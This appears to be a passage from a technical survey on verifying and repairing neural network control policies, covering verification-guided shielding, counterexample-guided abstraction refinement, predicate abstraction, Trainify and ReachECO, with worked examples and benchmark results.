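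The verifier was usually faster than the attack, but it timed out on the navigation problem, where failures were very rare. Of the 37 problems, the network methods found failures in 14 and the decision tree in 33. The network methods could attempt only 24 problems, because they don't support the requirements in the other 13.

Once the decision tree has identified a dangerous region, finding more failures takes few additional simulations. For an F-16 model, finding one failure took 400 simulations, and finding 50 took 500.

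### Splitting a policy's inputs into safe and unsafe regions

Proven-safe regions can also save time while a controller is operating. A shield that checks every action slows the controller down, even though actions rarely need correcting. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) turn the shield off wherever they have proved the policy's own action is safe.

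They first use random sampling to divide the policy's inputs into regions that look safe and regions with a known bad action. They then check only the regions that look safe with Marabou, the verifier used to choose the image noise in the TaxiNet stress test. If Marabou finds a bad action in a region, they reclassify that region as unsafe. Each policy had about 60,000 unsafe regions, so they finally merge neighbouring ones to let the program quickly look up whether the shield is needed. The merged regions can include some safe inputs, but the only effect is that the shield runs more often than necessary.

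The tests used Particle World, a simple task in which an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Five trained policies had no collisions in 100 random trials each, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. With a shield that was always on, an episode took 31 to 40 times as long as without one. With the verified regions, the shield was on 29 to 45 per cent of the time, and an episode took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield.

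The sampling took 4 to 8 minutes per policy, and the proofs took about two hours. In a second task, robot navigation without a map, Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs to save time. The regions in that task have only a statistical guarantee of safety, so turning off the shield inside them could occasionally allow an unsafe action.

A tester can't use these regions to discard start states, because each proof covers only one decision. But if the safety rules cover every action that leads directly to a collision, every run that ends in a collision must pass through an unsafe region. A guided search could therefore look for start states that lead into the unsafe regions.

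*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later work on shields, cites the method. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides states more finely, using a model of the environment. In "safe" states every action is acceptable, in "critical" states only some are, and in "dangerous" states every action is too risky. "Unsafe" states already violate the requirement. A tester could look for the policy's mistakes first in the critical states, where the choice of action matters most.

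### When a certificate hides failures

A tester can justifiably discard a region only if its certificate also holds in the simulator being searched. For example, a tester who simulates the original ACAS Xu networks can't discard the speed range that Bak and Tran proved safe only for the rounded networks.

In the TaxiNet studies, a mismatch could have caused testers to miss a serious failure. If they had used a proof about generated images to choose their start states, they would have discarded the one near the centre line from which AST steered the aircraft off the runway.

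One precaution is to keep some simulations for the certified regions. Using a tenth of the runs there lengthens the search of the remaining space by only about 11 per cent. But these runs are unlikely to reveal a rare failure. If one such run in a million fails, 3,000 of them have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a failure.

A more efficient check is whether each simulated step stays within the limits the verifier assumed. In the earlier toy loop, which multiplies the state by 0.55 instead of halving it, the first step from 0.8 differs from the model's prediction by 0.04. This reveals the mismatch even if the run ends safely. The tester should then put the affected regions back into the search until the verifier has repeated the proof with a large enough error allowance.

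## Can failures found by search make a verifier more precise?

Counterexample-guided refinement replays a verifier's abstract counterexamples and uses the results to decide what to do next:

1. Run the verifier. If no computed path reaches an unsafe state, the system is safe.
2. Otherwise, take one abstract path and try to follow it with the original controller and dynamics.
3. If a run follows the path to the end, report a real failure and stop.
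4. If no run does, find the step where the replay leaves the path, divide the states there more finely, and return to step 1.

Bak and Tran did something similar when they halved their ACAS Xu grid after a replay without a collision.

### A spurious path on a three-cell grid

Suppose a cart moves along a 3-metre track. It starts less than 1 metre from the left end, and any position at or beyond 2 metres is unsafe. At each step, the controller moves it:

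- forward by 0.6 metres if it is below 1 metre;
- back by 1 metre if it is between 1 and 1.7 metres;
- forward by 0.5 metres if it is at 1.7 metres or beyond.

The last rule is dangerous, but no run ever uses it, because the cart always turns back before it reaches 1.6 metres.

A verifier that divides the track into three 1-metre cells (A, B and C) can't detect this. It finds a path from A to C because some states in A lead to B and some states in B lead to C.

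| Step | Abstract path | Replay from 0.9 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cell A | 0.9 |
| 1 | Cell B | 1.5 |
| 2 | Cell C (unsafe) | 0.5, back in cell A |

The replay leaves the path at the second step. The path is spurious, because every start in A moves to between 0.6 and 1.6 metres, so none can follow it. A single replay wouldn't prove this, since another start might follow the path.

The verifier therefore has to divide cell B. If it keeps halving the part that causes the alarm, it needs three cuts, at 1.5, 1.75 and 1.625 metres. A failure search could suggest a single cut at 1.65 that would also work. A search that pushes the cart as far right as possible would get almost to 1.6 metres, and the dangerous rule begins at 1.7. Near misses can show where the verifier needs finer cells. The search needs no guarantee of its own, because the smaller cells still cover every state and a badly placed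 cut only wastes time.

Finding a real failure also saves the verifier from refining its grid needlessly. If the first rule moved the cart by 0.8 metres, a cart at 0.95 would move to 1.75 and then to 2.25. Dividing cells cannot remove that path, so a verifier that only refined its grid could continue indefinitely. One start in ten would fail within two steps, so a random search would soon find one.

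### Joining trajectory segments

Before applying this loop to neural policies, researchers used it to search for failures in hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. In *Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification for Hybrid Systems*, Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2014) build an abstract path from many short simulations. Each simulation starts at a random point in a cell that an earlier one reached, so there is usually a gap between the end of one simulation and the start of the next.

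The program looks for the chains of segments with the smallest total gap that lead from a start state to an unsafe state. It then shrinks the cells and simulates again, concentrating on the most promising chains. If every state in a cell is within ε of the cell's reference point, a chain of N segments has a total gap of at most 2Nε. After each round, the program simulates complete runs from the cells where those chains begin, and it stops if one fails.

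One test used the van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system. Only one of 1,000 random simulations reached the unsafe region. The refinement method found a failure after reducing ε from 1/4 to 1/16.

A tiny gap doesn't always mean that a failure is near. Zutshi and colleagues give the example of a system that stops for good when x + y reaches 4. One segment can end just before that line and the next can start just beyond it, so the gap can shrink towards zero even though no real run ever crosses the line. The method also can't prove safety, because it samples only part of the grid. And it can find a failure only if neighbouring start states fail too. A 2016 follow-up, *Symbolic-Numeric Reachability*, analyses the controller's software exactly and uses simulations only for the plant.

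*Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2019) instead obtains the abstract paths from reachability analysis. An optimiser then adjusts where each segment starts and how long it lasts until the gaps between segments close. The computed reachable sets limit both choices, so the optimiser has less to search.

With these limits, the optimiser found a failure in all 19 test problems, compared with 7 without them. It was slower with the limits on 4 of the 7 problems that both versions solved. None of the 19 systems has a learned controller.

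Across the 19 problems, the reachability analysis returned 1,847 abstract counterexamples, and the optimiser turned 48 of them into concrete failures. Some of the others were also real, because on two problems the version without limits confirmed more of the same paths than the version with limits. A verifier that classifies a counterexample as spurious whenever replay fails could therefore dismiss real failures.

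### Predicate abstraction for neural policies

The predicate abstraction of Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann needs a list of statements, such as "x is at most 5", by which to group states. Someone had to write this list by hand, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) identifies as an important limitation. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice. Their program starts with an empty list and repeats four steps:

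1. Compute which groups of states the policy can reach. If none contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.
2. Otherwise, take the actions along an abstract unsafe path and ask a solver whether they can lead from a start state to an unsafe one, ignoring the policy. If they can't, add statements about the condition that blocked them.
3. If they can, take one such run and check whether the policy would choose the same action in every state. If it would, the run is a real failure.
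4. If the policy chooses a different action in some state, add statements that separate this state from others in its group.

Step 4 deals with a kind of false alarm that ordinary predicate abstraction doesn't have. The move that an abstract path requires may be possible in a state where the network doesn't choose it. The path then exists only because the network chooses that move in another state of the same group.

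Suppose the path requires the policy to go left. The policy goes right in state (3, 7) but left in state (6, 7), which is in the same group. One method, witness splitting, separates the two states by adding the statement "the first number is less than 6". The other, concretization exclusion, separates (3, 7) from every other state. Both methods also trace the new statements back along the path. For example, if the previous action added 2 to the first number, the statement one step earlier is "the first number is less than 4".

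These statements only approximate the network's decision boundary, which may be slanted or curved. The program also has to add them sparingly, since 20 statements can produce about a million groups. But with too few statements, the groups are large and each question about the network takes longer to answer. In earlier tests on a sliding-tile puzzle, the analysis was fastest with an intermediate number of statements.

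Step 3 checks only one run, so it may miss another run with the same actions that really fails. To check all runs with those actions at once, the solver would need a copy of the network for every step. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still reaches the right answer eventually, because every state variable is a whole number within a fixed range and there are only finitely many states to separate.

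They compared their tool with nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, on problems adapted from AI planning. nuXmv was sometimes better at finding unsafe runs, but only their tool proved any policy safe. Better search in the abstract model often made their tool orders of magnitude faster. The tool requires a formal model of the task and supports only feedforward ReLU networks that choose among discrete actions.

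The later paper *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023) tailors the statements to the policy. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to systems with random outcomes.

### Trainify: refining the controller's own grid

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) uses counterexamples during training. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the box instead of the exact state. Every state in a box therefore gets the same action, and the verifier runs the network only once per box, as with the rounded ACAS Xu networks.

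After each round of training, a model checker tests the requirements. If one fails, the program divides the boxes where the requirement failed and trains the network again. In Jin and colleagues' example, a box covers positions from −1.0 to −0.8 and velocities from −0.5 to −0.3. If the requirement fails there, the program splits the box into four, each 0.1 wide in both directions.

The loop has no step that replays the counterexample in the original system. A false alarm can therefore lead to unnecessary boxes and more training, although the final proof is still valid.

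Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six control tasks, including MountainCar. They report that its controllers were more reliable and faster to verify than conventionally trained ones, with similar or higher rewards. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) later reported that its own method, which uses verification results to shape the reward, needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks.

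In the cart example, the controller stays the same however finely the verifier divides the track, so each proof is about the same system. But splitting a box in Trainify changes what the network can distinguish, and retraining can then change its actions anywhere.

Other methods keep the inputs as they are and retrain on the counterexamples, as VESPA does with its decision trees. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains a controller together with a certificate, a function that reduces safety over all steps to conditions on a single step. If Marabou finds a violation, the program adds nearby points to the training data, retrains and checks again. Such a loop produces a verified controller if it finishes, but it may never finish because retraining can introduce new failures.

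### ReachECO: repairing individual cells

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that repairs controllers without retraining them. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells with one action each, and it changes the action only in selected cells. The paper uses differentiable weightless controllers, which learn by gradient descent but run as circuits of small lookup tables.

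The repair has to look several steps ahead, because the mistake may come well before the failure. A car that is already too close to an obstacle can't avoid it by braking. ReachECO works as follows:

1. Compute the reachable boxes forward in time, including the states between control steps.
2. If a box may lead to a failure, look for another action that is safe there.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action that allows a safe continuation from there. Repeat as far back as necessary.
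4. Give all the resulting constraints to a solver, which chooses one action per cell and tries to stay close to the original controller.
5. Run the verification again from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

The program also stores "losing" states, from which no available action can prevent a failure, so it doesn't have to search them again.

ReachECO also refines the verifier in one respect. To save time, it merges reachable boxes that lie in the same cell, which makes the result less precise. When a merged box triggers an alarm, the program recomputes that step without merging. If the alarm disappears, ReachECO leaves the controller unchanged and stops merging at that point in later runs.

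Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of ReachECO. Any repaired controller it returns is safe from the whole start set for the stated horizon, or forever if the reachable set stops growing. It always finishes, though it may return "unknown". If any controller on the same grid would pass the verifier's checks, ReachECO finds one that does, provided it tries every action and the solver doesn't run out of time. They describe such an exhaustive search as largely aspirational.

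### Results on three benchmarks

In the first benchmark, adaptive cruise control (ACC), a car has to avoid hitting another car that drives at constant speed. Each of the five original controllers crashed in 12 to 33 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for all time, and none crashed in another 1,000 runs.

Kresse and colleagues compared it with methods that retrain the network or attach a patch. Some of these methods require the losing states to be known in advance.

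| Method | Knows the losing states | Proved safe | Time (s) | States where the action changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 | 8.2% |
| Reachability and retraining | Yes | Yes | 25 | 96.9% |
| ReLU network, verifier and retraining | Yes | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8% |
| ReLU network, verifier and patch | Yes | Not checked | 88 | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only new action | No | Yes | 19 | 12.6% |
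| ReLU network, retraining on a safety reward | No | No | 47 | 41.4% |

The patch changed the fewest states, but the verifier couldn't handle the patched network. The ReLU network was safer to begin with than most of the controllers that ReachECO repaired. ReachECO's speed depended partly on the task being easy, since full braking is always the safest choice. Its search became infeasible on the full start set when it had to choose among 11 actions without knowing the losing states. The model's brakes are also unrealistically strong, at about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

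The second benchmark, Docking2D, is the spacecraft problem that no tool in the ARCH competition has settled. ReachECO certified three newly trained controllers all the way to docking, from a larger start region than the competition's. This result doesn't settle the problem for the competition's own controller, which is a conventional neural network.

| Controller | Safe runs from the start region, before repair | Cells changed | Mean reward before and after | Time (hours) |
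|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 5 | 3.066, 3.066 | 0.25 |
| Second | 100% | None | 2.994, 2.994 | 0.38 |
| Third | 75.9% | 3,309 | 3.003, 3.060 | 1.09 |

Even the 3,309 cells make up less than 0.001 per cent of the controller's grid. The second controller needed no repair, but it fails in about 4 per cent of runs that start 130 metres from the dock, many of them outside the certified region.

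In the third benchmark, Car2D, a car has to steer past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the verifier found a possible failure at the third step. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 cells and certified the new controller in 42 seconds.

### Repairing a false alarm

Kresse and colleagues say that the Car2D alarm may have been false. Simulated runs almost never entered some of the repaired cells. Those cells could contain rare failures, or real runs might never reach them. ReachECO doesn't have to distinguish between these cases, because it only searches for a controller that passes the verifier.

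Repairing a false alarm can make a controller worse, depending on where the repair changes it. In the cart example, suppose rounding makes the verifier report that the cart can reach 1.75 metres. ReachECO could make the cart move back from 1.7 metres onwards. The original controller was already safe, but the change would do no harm, because no run reaches 1.7 metres.

If the cart couldn't move back from there, the program would have to change an earlier action. It might shorten the first move from 0.6 to 0.5 metres, which would slow every run to prevent a failure that could never happen. A looser verifier is more likely to cause such changes, and it may also reject every possible repair.

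The published results show little loss of reward from the repairs. The first docking controller's mean reward didn't change after its five repairs. It had no failures in its simulated runs, so those repairs may also have been responses to false alarms. For ACC, the mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. But each collision carries a penalty of 2,000 points, so the increase doesn't show whether the repairs lowered the reward in runs that were already safe.

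Failure search could help distinguish real alarms from false ones before a repair. For Car2D, a tester could search for start states from which the original controller enters the 39 cells and then hits an obstacle. One such run would confirm a fault. If the search found none, a more precise verifier could try to prove the original controller safe, and a proof would make the repair unnecessary.
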